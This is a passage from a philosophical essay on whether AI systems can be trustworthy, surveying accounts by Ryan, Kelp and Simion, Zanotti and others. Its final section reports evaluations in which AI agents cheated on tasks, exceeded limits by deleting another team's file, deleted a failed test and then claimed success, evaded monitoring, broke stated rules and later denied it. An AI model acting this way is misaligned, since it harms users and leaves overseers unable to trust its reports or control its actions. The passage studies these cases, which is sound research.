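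The comparison with the sun goes too far, because developers built the diagnostic AI to help patients. The sun does not rise to help anyone, and the homeowner does not leave at nine for the thief's benefit. Some accounts of machine trustworthiness start from this difference.

Hatherley's main worry is that AI could replace doctors' judgement, whereas a thermometer only informs it. If an AI system became clearly better at diagnosis, he argues, doctors would have a duty to defer to it, as they would to a more knowledgeable colleague. Patients would then rely on a machine for decisions they used to entrust to a person, and would lose some of what makes their relationship with doctors valuable. When he wrote, there was little evidence that AI could match doctors. In one review he cites, only 14 of 31,587 articles had tested both on the same data.

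Better diagnostic systems make the worry more pressing, but patients would still have a lot to trust doctors with. A doctor has to decide which system to use, notice when a patient is unlike the people it was tested on, and explain a frightening result. Some patients would gladly give up part of their relationship with their doctor for fewer missed cancers.

### The practical case against the phrase

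Calling AI trustworthy might do harm even if the numbered argument fails, so Durán and Pozzi separate the claim that trusting AI is impossible from the claim that it is undesirable. Critics say the label devalues trust between people, encourages people to see machines as human, and helps makers avoid responsibility.

Durán and Pozzi cite DeCamp and Tilburt, who warn that promoting trust in AI "could erode a deeper, moral sense of trust" and lead people to undervalue doctors whom machines outperform. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) summarises the historian Ute Frevert's study of German documents, which offers some evidence of what happens when people use the word more widely. In the eighteenth century people spoke mostly of trust in God, in the nineteenth of trust in family and friends, and in the twentieth increasingly of trust in organisations and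 officials. The word lost some of its moral meaning as people applied it to roles and competence, as the critics would predict, but it became a mainly ethical term again in the later twentieth century.

The worry that people see machines as human is better supported for AI in general than for the phrase "trustworthy AI". Paaßen and colleagues think the phrase adds to a widespread tendency to humanise AI, but they also point out that chatbots speak our language, which would encourage the tendency whatever we called them. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a survey of Africans, asked respondents what trust meant to them. Some definitions covered only people, and others also covered machines. One respondent described trust as believing that someone is good and honest, "or that something is safe and reliable", and so applied the word to things without expecting them to be honest. Researchers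 could better test the phrase's effect by describing the same system as "trustworthy" to some people and "reliable" to others, then asking both groups whether it cares about them and who is to blame for its mistakes.

The critics' claim that calling AI trustworthy helps companies avoid responsibility would matter most if it were true. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson predicts that malicious developers will try to escape liability by blaming their software's autonomy. They have an obvious incentive, but they could make this excuse without calling the software trustworthy. Ryan himself notes that makers of self-driving cars were accepting responsibility for them. The European guidelines also include audits and redress in what "trustworthy" means, so a company that followed them would find it harder to avoid blame. To support their claim, the critics would need evidence that companies use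 the label to deflect complaints, but so far their argument rests mainly on the incentive.

Freiman (2022) surveys these criticisms in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*. The title borrows a phrase from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European expert group and then called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" and a marketing story invented by industry. He still considered the guidelines the best available starting point for further discussion.

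Freiman's critics share a conclusion but disagree on other points. Bryson thinks that only peers can trust each other, and that AI systems are not our peers. Margit Sutrop describes trust as two-way communication in which the trustee expresses competence, goodwill and commitment. She would allow trust in human-like AI, or in the people behind an AI system, but not in a system built for one task. Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong accept that "trustworthy AI" is achievable in principle if the term includes the humans involved, but they object to selling it as a ready-made label and want the public to help shape the technology.

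Freiman agrees that trusting the wrong thing can lead us to hold the wrong party responsible, but doubts that anyone can replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". He thinks the phrase is too well established, and that correcting people would waste scholars' limited time. He would rather scholars study why people distrust AI, which can reveal who is gaining power over whom, and work with groups that have had no say in how AI is developed.

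He was right about the phrase, which European law now uses. It may still be misleading despite its popularity, but an example from Paaßen and colleagues suggests that replacing it would achieve little. They imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system, certified by independent agencies, to predict customers' future illnesses and raises premiums accordingly. Customers still have good reason for distrust, because the insurer profits if the system overestimates their risks. Calling the system "reliable" instead of "trustworthy" would not warn them of this.

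### Where the premises can be resisted

The first premise is that trustworthiness requires more than reliability. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* reports that Malle and Ullman studied how ordinary people use words related to trust and found two broad groups, which they call performance trust (being reliable and capable) and moral trust (being sincere and ethical). If performance trust is a real kind of trust, a reliable machine can be worthy of it. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) similarly defines a system's trustworthiness by a set of "contracts" that state what the system must do in a given setting.

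*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) defends the premise by arguing that technical criteria are essential but cannot produce genuine trust where AI affects people's lives in morally significant ways. It draws on African traditions in which both parties to trust are vulnerable and responsible. This is plausible as an account of moral trust. Ordinary usage cannot show that machines deserve moral trust, but it suggests that a developer who calls a system trustworthy may be claiming something more modest. Critics can fairly ask which kind of trust the developer means.

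Someone who accepts that there is an extra factor can still reject the second premise's list of candidates. Hawley's commitment account, for example, requires no particular motive or feeling. Ryan includes commitment in his normative account but adds that the trustee must be fit to blame. It is unclear whether Hawley can avoid this addition. If wrongful distrust calls for an apology, as she thinks, a broken commitment presumably does too, so her account may still require that the trustee can be held responsible.

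The third premise, that AI systems have no motives, emotions or responsibility, was reasonable in 2020 for the systems its defenders had in mind. Ryan limited his argument to "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, because the European guidelines concerned such systems and anything more general was "still speculative". He described AI as acting on criteria or rules that its designers had put into it. Hatherley's examples were programs that detected eye disease, predicted which patients would return to hospital, and helped to discover drugs. Both were writing more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Narrow programs, such as one that sorts photographs of moles, still have no motives.

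Some writers treated the premise as true by definition. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which develops an account of trust based on contracts, states that AI has no real intent "by definition as an automation". But we cannot learn what a particular system is like from a definition. If we found that a system had intentions, we would have to conclude either that it was not an automation or that the definition was wrong.

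Ryan's description fits language models badly. One model can advise on a rash, write software and draft a contract, and its developers train it on examples instead of writing rules for each task. This removes one of his reasons for the premise, but the premise could still be true, since a system can act without explicit rules and still have no motives. Developers' descriptions do not settle the matter either. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues quote Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which calls honesty "a core aspect of our vision for Claude's ethical character", but this describes what Anthropic hopes to build and does not show whether it has succeeded.

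Each part of the premise needs its own evidence. Researchers can test for motives by checking whether a system pursues the same aim in very different situations, including when it has no sign that anyone is watching, and whether its internal processing reflects that aim. Feelings are harder to investigate, because a model trained on human writing will tend to talk about feelings whether or not it has any. Responsibility is only partly empirical. Researchers can test whether a system understands what people expect of it and changes its conduct in response to reasons, but people would still have to decide whether blaming it made sense. A language model might turn out to have motives but no feelings, and not be a fit target for blame. It would still not be trustworthy on Ryan's affective and normative accounts, but Hatherley could no longer say that it lacked motivation entirely.

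## Accounts on which machines can be trustworthy

A program that sorts photographs of moles has no goodwill and cannot take the blame for a mistake, so Ryan and Hatherley conclude that it can never be trustworthy. Other philosophers reply that goodwill and blame matter to the trustworthiness of *people*, and they look for something a machine could have instead. This substitute has to add something to reliability, because Ryan already accepts that a machine can be reliable without being trustworthy.

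### From commitments to obligations

Kelp and Simion offer the most detailed proposal, and in *Trustworthy AI* (2024) they restate it and answer four critics. They reached it partly by asking whether machines could fit Hawley's account, on which trustworthy people keep their commitments whatever their motives.

A diagnostic AI's design might commit it to behaving in certain ways, even though the AI makes no promises. On this reading, it is committed to finding tumours because its designers built it to find them.

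The idea that a system's commitments come from its design has an absurd consequence. One imaginary system cannot recognise even the simplest and most common tumours because its designers made a mistake in their plan. Another crashes whenever it meets such a tumour because its design includes an instruction that makes it crash. Both work exactly as designed, so the idea implies that both are as trustworthy as a system that finds the tumours.

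Hawley replies, in the human case, that taking on a role brings further commitments. Perhaps a diagnostic AI likewise takes on the commitments of its role, but it is unclear where these would come from, because each product has its own design and there is no design for diagnostic AI in general.

On Hawley's account, people can also be trustworthy by making very few commitments. This is more plausible for a cautious friend than for a self-driving car that refuses every destination. We wouldn't call the car trustworthy, even though it would never break a commitment.

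Kelp and Simion therefore replace commitments with obligations. On their account, being trustworthy in some matter means being disposed to meet one's obligations in that matter. A person is trustworthy to collect the children from school if she is disposed to meet her obligation to collect them. People acquire obligations in many ways, but an AI system acquires them from its functions.

### Two kinds of function

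The heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts that pumped blood kept our ancestors alive, which helps explain why hearts still exist. There is therefore a fact about what a heart should do, although nobody designed it and it has no intentions. A heart that beats too irregularly to pump blood is malfunctioning.

Artefacts can have two kinds of function. A *design function* comes from the maker's intentions, and even a failed invention has one. An *etiological function* comes from a history of success. People kept making knives, for example, because cutting things with them was useful. Most knives have both, since their makers also intended them to cut. On this account, the etiological function takes priority if the two conflict, because it reflects what reliably works, and designers tend to adopt what works.

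This explains what is wrong with the two faulty systems. Cancer-diagnostic AI remains in use because it recognises tumours, so both systems ought to do so. They fail to, even though they follow their designs perfectly.

On this account, trustworthiness comes in degrees. A system is maximally trustworthy to do a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its function-based obligations to do it, and it is more trustworthy the closer it comes to this maximum. Calling a system "trustworthy" without naming a task means that it comes close enough to the maximum on the tasks that matter in the conversation. Context determines which tasks matter and how close the system must come.

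Suppose we could score these dispositions from 0 to 1, and a system scored 0.99 for recognising common melanomas, 0.95 for rejecting blurred photographs and 0.80 for recognising rare melanomas. A clinic where a doctor examines every unusual mole may require at least 0.90 on only the first two tasks, in which case its staff would be right to call the system trustworthy. A patient using it at home, with no doctor to catch the rare cases, may need at least 0.90 on all three, and would then be wrong to call it trustworthy.

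The account also gives a reason for including or excluding items on lists like the European Commission's seven requirements. A system that scores mortgage applicants should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their credit. A diagnostic system may not need to explain as much to patients, since most would not understand the medical details. That reasoning seems hasty, because a patient could make good use of a simple explanation, such as that her photograph was too dark.

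Fairness is harder to derive from a history of success. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, point out that some skin-cancer algorithms perform significantly worse on dark skin. Suppose that most clinics buying such systems had light-skinned patients. Success on light skin might then explain why the systems survived, and their history would not clearly require them to work on dark skin. That history fits both a narrow description of their function, as recognising tumours on light skin, and a broader one, as recognising tumours in anybody.

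The account separates trustworthiness from consistency, which is one kind of reliability. A classifier that misses every melanoma is perfectly consistent, but it fails to do what it should. However, a thermometer has a function too, so on this account an accurate thermometer is trustworthy in the same sense as an accurate diagnostic AI. The account therefore loses Baier's distinction between things that disappoint us and people who let us down.

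### Song and Choi

Fei Song defends the goodwill account and objects that if AI systems could be trustworthy, they could also betray us, and it seems wrong to say that they could. Kelp and Simion reply that something can be trustworthy even when nobody ought to trust it. For example, an honest woman remains trustworthy even if a prankster spreads convincing evidence that she is a liar. The possibility of betrayal therefore doesn't follow from trustworthiness as directly as Song's objection needs.

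They also question whether betrayal by an AI is so strange. They argue that if we can be betrayed wherever we are entitled to a normative expectation, then an AI system can betray us, because its functions settle what it ought to do. By the same reasoning, a patient's own heart could betray her by failing. The "ought" that comes from a function is more than a prediction, since a failing heart still ought to pump. But it doesn't give her anyone to hold responsible, and Walker takes holding someone responsible to be part of a normative expectation.

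Their appeal to ordinary speech is more persuasive. People say they trust their well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck. Anyone who thinks trust in machines is impossible has to explain why so many people talk as if it were possible. One explanation, which Ryan could accept, is that "trust" also has a less demanding sense.

Kelp and Simion also give a practical argument. AI systems are now much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and patients may refuse to rely on systems they do not trust. They conclude that we need an account on which trusting AI can be rational. Their argument is a good reason to show patients how accurate the systems are, but the benefits of using a tool are not evidence about what trustworthiness is.

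Song proposes that we trust whole networks of people and machines, provided that the people have goodwill and are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion answer that such a network can still be unjust. For example, a clinic with kind staff and accurate software might call patients only in the morning, so that people who work at night wait longest for appointments. Every part meets Song's conditions, but night workers have good reason not to trust the clinic to treat them fairly.

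Dong-yong Choi objects that someone disposed to do more than duty requires is more trustworthy than someone who merely does their duty. Kelp and Simion reply by comparing two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker every Friday. Parents may prefer that nursery without thinking it more trustworthy. They might think it more trustworthy if it served more fruit instead, but serving healthy food is plausibly one of a nursery's obligations. The same reply works for AI. A classifier that also detects a second suspicious mole at the edge of a photograph is more useful, but it is more trustworthy only if detecting such things is part of its task.

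Choi also denies that having a function creates an obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that they never claimed this without qualification. A satellite navigation device that nobody installs in a car violates no obligation by failing to guide people, because it only has to guide them when it is working normally in normal conditions. This reply clarifies what the obligation is, but it does not explain why a function should create one. Kelp and Simion could say they mean "obligation" only in the weak sense in which a heart ought to pump blood. But then a healthy heart is trustworthy too, and this kind of trustworthiness is very different from what people want in a friend or a doctor.

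### Carter and Nyrup

J. Adam Carter accepts that AI systems can have obligations and asks which functions create them. Some functions are *representational*: the system's job is to represent something accurately, as when it identifies a tumour or a face. Others are practical, such as writing computer programs, as Google DeepMind's AlphaCode does, or keeping people watching, as YouTube's recommender system does.

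This creates a dilemma. If only representational functions count, AlphaCode and many other systems cannot be trustworthy, however well they work. Carter thinks this would exclude too many systems. If practical functions also count, YouTube's recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it does everything it should to keep people watching, even by promoting conspiracy theories.

Kelp and Simion choose the second option. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which is not among its functions. The harm it does may be a reason to change it or stop using it, but does not make it less trustworthy.

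This is consistent, but it leaves out the person doing the trusting. Keeping people watching brings in advertising revenue, which helps explain why the recommender still exists. A viewer may want it to do something quite different, such as give her accurate information about vaccines. Her interests can determine which of the recommender's obligations matter to her, but they cannot give it new ones. Jones, by contrast, defines trustworthiness in relation to a particular person who is counting on the trustee.

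Rune Nyrup tries to repair the account by basing obligations on the norms that *should* govern a social practice. An AI system that plays a human-like role in diagnosis would have to meet the standards that diagnosis ought to meet. To exclude unjust practices, Nyrup suggests defining social practices as ways of coordinating that benefit everyone or let people hold each other accountable.

Kelp and Simion object that the recommender might then not belong to a social practice, so the repair would not explain what is wrong with the recommender. They also think it implausible that robots come under moral norms just because they have replaced factory workers. Nyrup could answer that a welding robot should meet the safety standards its human predecessor met, without being to blame if it fails, just as we can say that a heart ought to pump blood without blaming it when it doesn't.

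### Trust without checking

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define trust without reference to obligations. On their view, as Durán and Pozzi explain, a doctor begins by relying on a medical AI while monitoring its performance and updating her beliefs about it. If she continues to rely on it but no longer feels any need to monitor it, she has *simple trust*. If she also believes the system is trustworthy, she has *paradigmatic trust*, which is what most people writing about trustworthy AI have in mind.

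Suppose a dermatologist rechecks the first 300 moles that the AI classifies and finds no mistakes. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 300 independent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. She has good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, at least for patients like these, so she stops rechecking. Her reliance has become simple trust, although the AI has not changed. A colleague who relied on the AI without ever checking it would also have simple trust, but without her evidence.

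Simple trust fits the case of the parent who secretly follows the teenager's car, but monitoring does not clearly separate trust from reliance. We rely on floors and bridges for years without checking them, and Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should need constant monitoring when trust does not. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), on how AI affects doctors' thinking, adopts Ferrario's definition but calls this kind of trust "a thinner species of reliance". That description is fair, because the account shows how a doctor's attitude can develop but leaves open what makes a system worthy of trust.

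A software update may make the dermatologist's 300 checks out of date. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario offers a test of whether an AI system is still the same system after its developers retrain it. The retrained system must perform the same technical function, be judged by the same criteria of trustworthiness and stay at a compatible level on them. If retraining made the classifier much worse on dark skin, it could count as a different system, and her earlier checks would no longer support relying on it. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires someone to measure the new version, so the dermatologist can stop monitoring only if someone else continues.

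### Intentions in a thin sense

In *Intentional machines*, Starke and colleagues (2022) try to keep a role for something like a human motive in trust. They distinguish three aspects of trust (reliability, competence and intentions) and argue that medical AI has intentions of a technically mediated kind, though they do not claim that it has beliefs or desires.

According to Durán and Pozzi, Starke and colleagues base their argument on an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, a Berlin door key that people cannot remove from the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps to enforce a rule, Starke and colleagues count it as an agent in a minimal sense. They reason that if a key can be an agent, so can an AI system that adapts to its surroundings and influences them. On this account, we have less reason to trust a system's intentions if it has discriminatory effects, and more if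 we can interpret its workings.

Tying trustworthiness to intentions separates it from reliability, because a system could work accurately and consistently towards a bad end. But the intention behind the Berlin key, which forces its user to lock the door, belongs to whoever wanted the door locked. Discrimination is also a poor guide to intentions. A classifier may do badly on dark skin because its developers had too few photographs of it, without anyone intending the result. Calling this a bad intention blurs the difference between malice and carelessness, which matters a great deal when we judge people.

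Chen (2021) takes a similar position in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*. According to Durán and Pozzi, Chen thinks AI systems have "derived intentionality" because they are products of human intentional action. Chen holds that engineers should aim for "trust-responsiveness", a disposition to prove reliable when others trust the system.

Much depends on what counts as responding to trust. A thermometer gives the same reading whether or not anyone trusts it, so it could be reliable without responding to trust. But developers might have a diagnostic AI ask whether a doctor will review its answer, and run additional checks if the patient will act on the answer alone. It would then behave differently because someone was depending on it. This resembles what Jones requires, although a simple rule could produce the same behaviour without the system treating the patient's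 dependence as a reason.

In *What is it like to trust a rock?*, Lewis and Marsh (2022) start from the fact that people already use trust as a rule of thumb when dealing with AI. They think reserving intentions, agency and trust for humans would be unjustified "human exceptionalism". They care about how a system functions and how others perceive and reason about it.

Marsh develops the argument in *The Elephant in the Room*, a chapter of an online textbook. He points out that people trust horses and dogs, which may not know that anyone is trusting them. He also describes experiments from the 1990s by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, in which people worked on a task with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer were positive about it, while those who used a different one gave more varied and sometimes negative ratings. The first group behaved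 as if they did not want to hurt the computer's feelings, although they knew it was a machine.

The experiments help show that people treat computers socially, which designers should take into account. They do not show that computers deserve trust. Marsh would agree, since he says people can choose to trust something they know is untrustworthy. The comparison with animals also has limits. A dog wants things, grows attached to its owner and can learn what she expects. If an AI system does none of these things, trust in dogs is a poor model for trust in AI.

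### A separate concept for machines

Zanotti and colleagues accept that current AI systems have no motivations, will or moral obligations, and they do not look for a machine equivalent of a motive. They argue that trust in AI is a different notion from trust between people. They ask what the idea of trustworthy AI is supposed to achieve, rather than starting with a theory of human trust and checking whether machines fit it.

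Some defenders of the word "trustworthy" argue that it is useful because it covers both performance and ethics, while "reliable" covers only performance. They cite the European guidelines, where accuracy and resistance to attack fall under only one of the seven requirements and most of the others are ethical. An accurate system can still treat people unfairly or leave nobody able to challenge its decisions.

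Both notions require an ethical component as well as reliability. Both also give people some assurance when they are vulnerable and cannot be sure what will happen. For example, someone climbing an old ladder trusts a colleague to hold it steady. The colleague might get distracted, but has a moral obligation not to let the climber fall on purpose. With AI, ethical constraints on a system's design and use are meant to provide similar assurance.

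This account separates trustworthiness from reliability more clearly than the others. It also explains why Zanotti and colleagues can call AI trustworthy without saying the same of lifts or thermostats. They think AI is special because it increasingly makes or shapes important decisions, works with little human guidance and is often too opaque for people to follow.

The weak point of this account is the assurance. Jessie has her own obligation, which she can recognise and act on, whereas a classifier's developers decide to test it on dark skin and the clinic decides to let doctors overrule it. One could therefore argue that the developers and the clinic are trustworthy and the classifier is merely well made. Zanotti and colleagues also agree with Ryan about what current machines lack. They still disagree with him mainly about whether the shared core is substantial enough to justify using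 the same word.

Other researchers have begun to use the distinction. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025) applies it to smartphone apps for people with diabetes, and describes the common core as reliance, adherence to ethical principles, and risk or vulnerability. These apps are a good test of the approach because a patient who acts on an app's advice about her blood sugar is vulnerable even if nobody supposes the app cares about her.

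### Systems that help decide who qualifies

Another way to avoid calling every good tool trustworthy is to limit which systems the word applies to. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) limit it to systems that inform decisions about whether a person qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment, such as a bank's decision about who gets a loan or a judge's decision about whom to detain before trial.

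One account models AI on institutions and treats an AI system as something distributed across a larger organisation. On this account, such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts about the decision, and publicly provides evidence of both. The account's proponents think existing accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents or reduce it to reliability, and they want to avoid both results.

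Whether the mole classifier falls within this limit depends on how the clinic uses it. If it only gives a doctor a second opinion, it resembles a tool. If the clinic uses its output to decide who qualifies for an urgent appointment, it can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. It might then have to take into account that a patient has already waited six months, for example, or leave that to a staff member who can.

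The second condition goes beyond reliability, but the staff may be the only ones responding to morally important facts. If a nurse notices the long wait and moves the patient up the list, the organisation, but not the software, has responded to such a fact. Purves and colleagues can accept this because they include the surrounding institution in their account, though this makes the account less about machines than it first appears.

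It is harder to defend limiting trustworthiness to systems that decide whether people qualify for something. On this view, a self-driving car is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, even though its passengers depend on it for their lives and its choices also affect pedestrians.

### A perfect system with a harmful purpose

Suppose a government uses face recognition to find its peaceful critics in photographs of crowds, so that the police can arrest them. The system never misses a critic and never mistakes anyone else for one.

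Kelp and Simion would have to call this a trustworthy system for finding critics. On their view, a gang member's readiness to kill on his boss's orders likewise counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member, however terrible the act. Moral norms would still forbid the police to use the system. Even if only representational functions counted, the system would be trustworthy, because identifying faces correctly is a representational function.

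The comparison with the gang member is fair, but he is trustworthy *to his boss*, and a shopkeeper he robs has no reason to call him trustworthy. Similarly, a police officer might call the face-recognition system trustworthy, while a critic would not. If trustworthiness depends only on the system and its task, it is hard to explain why both are right.

Ferrario's account describes the officer well. Once he stops reviewing the matches before making arrests, he has simple trust in the system. But the critics do not rely on the system at all, so the account explains little about their side.

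According to Starke and colleagues, the system is perfectly reliable and competent, and the disagreement is about its intentions. The officer shares the system's purpose and so has reason to trust it, while the critics have reason to distrust it. This seems right, although the purpose plainly comes from the government. Durán and Pozzi report that Lewis and Marsh connect an AI system's ability to betray us with its purpose and with the possibility of deception. That would help explain why the case would be worse if the government had told the public that the cameras were there to find missing children.

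Zanotti and colleagues can call the system reliable but untrustworthy, because it harms people and violates their autonomy. Purves and colleagues can say the same if using it to choose whom to arrest counts as deciding who qualifies for harmful treatment. The system is competent, and the police could publish proof of its accuracy, but peaceful criticism does not justify arresting anyone.

These verdicts apply to the officer as much as to the critics. Our judgements about people are different, since the officer could truthfully call a loyal human informer trustworthy. This suggests that Zanotti and colleagues are describing a separate notion. Their notion is also more useful for a public label, because the people a system affects are often not the people who bought it.

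A label of this kind would depend on how the software is used as well as on the software itself. Another country's police might use the same program to find missing children, with parents' consent and an officer checking each match. Zanotti and colleagues could call the program trustworthy there and untrustworthy in the first country, even though the code is identical.

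## Whether present AI systems have motives or commitments

A face-recognition program has no aim of its own, so governments can use it to hunt their critics or to find missing children. It is harder to tell whether language models have aims, because companies now run them as agents that carry out long tasks, choose their own methods and often write out their reasoning as they go. Some of that reasoning refers to rules, promises and what the user would want.

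### Three standards for having a motive

Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent to check 200 patients' records for allergies, and the agent reads all 200 even though nobody would notice if it skipped some. Whether the agent wanted to do the job properly depends on what counts as wanting something.

On a behavioural standard, an AI system has a motive or commitment if that is the best explanation of its conduct. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind, on which a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. He was willing to describe even a thermostat this way. Requiring the *best* explanation rules thermostats out, because a description of the wiring is just as simple and predicts just as much. In 2025 Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied an approach similar to Dennett's to ChatGPT.

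A causal standard requires an internal state that functions as a motive. The state has to last, combine with the system's information about its situation, and produce different actions toward the same end in different circumstances. An agent running a fixed routine for opening files could read all 200 records without any such state. David Chalmers argued in 2025 that researchers should try to identify attitudes such as beliefs and desires in the internal workings of AI systems. That research could provide the kind of evidence this standard requires.

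On one standard, having a motive requires feeling, because wanting something means that it matters to you, and nothing matters to a system that has no experiences. Ryan relies on this standard when he denies that AI can care about anything. John Searle held the related view that a state counts as mental only if it could in principle be conscious. Behavioral experiments cannot settle whether a system meets this standard, since a system without feelings might behave exactly like one that has them.

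Accounts of trustworthiness differ in what they require. The goodwill that Baier requires may well have to be felt. Jones's later account requires only that the trustee treat someone's dependence as a reason, and a state that meets the causal standard could satisfy that requirement. Hawley's account requires commitments but not motives.

Good conduct in a language model also has two rival explanations. One is imitation. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a model may produce what a conscientious assistant would say and do, as an actor plays a doctor. The other is reward-seeking, in which the model aims at whatever its training scored highly. Imitation might involve no motive. Reward-seeking is a motive, but it resembles Charlie's reason for keeping John's secret, and most accounts would not accept it as a basis for trust.

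### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Someone who cares about doing honest work usually does it on dull tasks as well as important ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

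Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
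| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent, so small differences near the top of the table mean little. But the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be noise.

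A low rate of shortcuts could reflect a stable aim of doing what the user wants, or it could mean that the developer trained the model on many similar tests and penalised shortcuts. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from memorising them, but a model could still recognise that it is being tested.

The average also doesn't show how each model's cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, and so would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first pattern suggests a blind spot about one kind of task, while the second suggests that the model's aim of doing honest work, if it has one, is slightly weak everywhere. Results for each scenario would therefore be better evidence about motives than the ranking is.

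Models that rarely cheat do not necessarily do well on other tests. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A model may also rarely cheat but often guess when it does not know an answer. These results fit O'Neill's advice to ask what we are trusting someone to do, and they make it less likely that a single motive of trustworthiness underlies a model's behavior.

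Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that petty cheating predicts worse conduct when more is at stake. This view has some support. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than separate tricks.

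The model might have learned a general aim, such as getting a high score by any means. It might also have learned a role, so that after cheating many times it keeps acting like the sort of character who cheats. Researchers could distinguish these by telling some models during training that the shortcuts are allowed. Taking a permitted shortcut is not cheating, so those models should not learn the role and the misconduct should not spread. An aim of scoring highly would remain, because the shortcuts would still raise the score.

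*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers another way to tell a general aim from a list of habits. The benchmark builds shortcuts into programming tasks so that a computer can detect when an agent takes one. Some prompts tell the agent more about the shortcuts than others, so researchers can test whether a warning also prevents kinds of cheating that it does not mention. An agent that had only learned to obey prohibitions would avoid the listed shortcuts and use the rest, while one that cared about the purpose of the task would not need a full list.

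Misconduct also occurs outside tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which people used agents to write software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, so it had the information it left out of its report.

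The behavioural standard supports attributing a motive in that case, because an aim of appearing to have finished would explain both the deletion and the agent's silence about it. But the agent's summary also resembles the cheerful progress reports that people write at work, which often leave out what went wrong, so the agent may have been copying that style. Researchers could test between these explanations by varying whether the user would mind the deletion. An agent that was concealing something should mention harmless deletions more often than ones the user would mind, while an agent copying a style should omit both equally often.

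*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against what their users clearly intended, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. These cases show what agents can do, but not how often they do it. The compilers chose incidents in which they judged the agent had acted deliberately, so the list is not independent evidence that agents do so.

### Keeping an undertaking when it becomes costly

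To test whether a system has commitments in Hawley's sense, researchers need to give it something to gain by breaking one, because anyone can keep a commitment that requires no sacrifice.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests that bear on this question. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or if the rules explicitly prohibited it. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A separate language model reviewed the full record of each model's reasoning and actions. Because it may have missed some cases, AISI treats the reported cheating rates as lower bounds.

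Some models had noticed the rules they broke. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. Constantin adds that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

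If a person knowingly broke a rule and then denied it, we would assume that something mattered more to her than keeping the rule. With a model, the hesitation and the denial may both imitate how people write about rules and accusations. If its training had rewarded solving the task, reward-seeking would also explain why it went ahead. The model may even have denied cheating by honest mistake, because it did not classify its actions as cheating. Testers could check this by showing it the same actions in another model's record. If it called them cheating there but denied cheating itself, ignorance of the rules would not explain the denial.

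The most direct evidence on whether AI systems keep promises comes from Apollo Research's 2025 *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. The safety organisation found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes broke an explicit promise never to use forbidden tools, although it was deceptive less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

A broken promise does not show that GPT-5 had no commitments, because people often break commitments they have. Finding that promising made no difference to what the model did would be stronger evidence against commitment.

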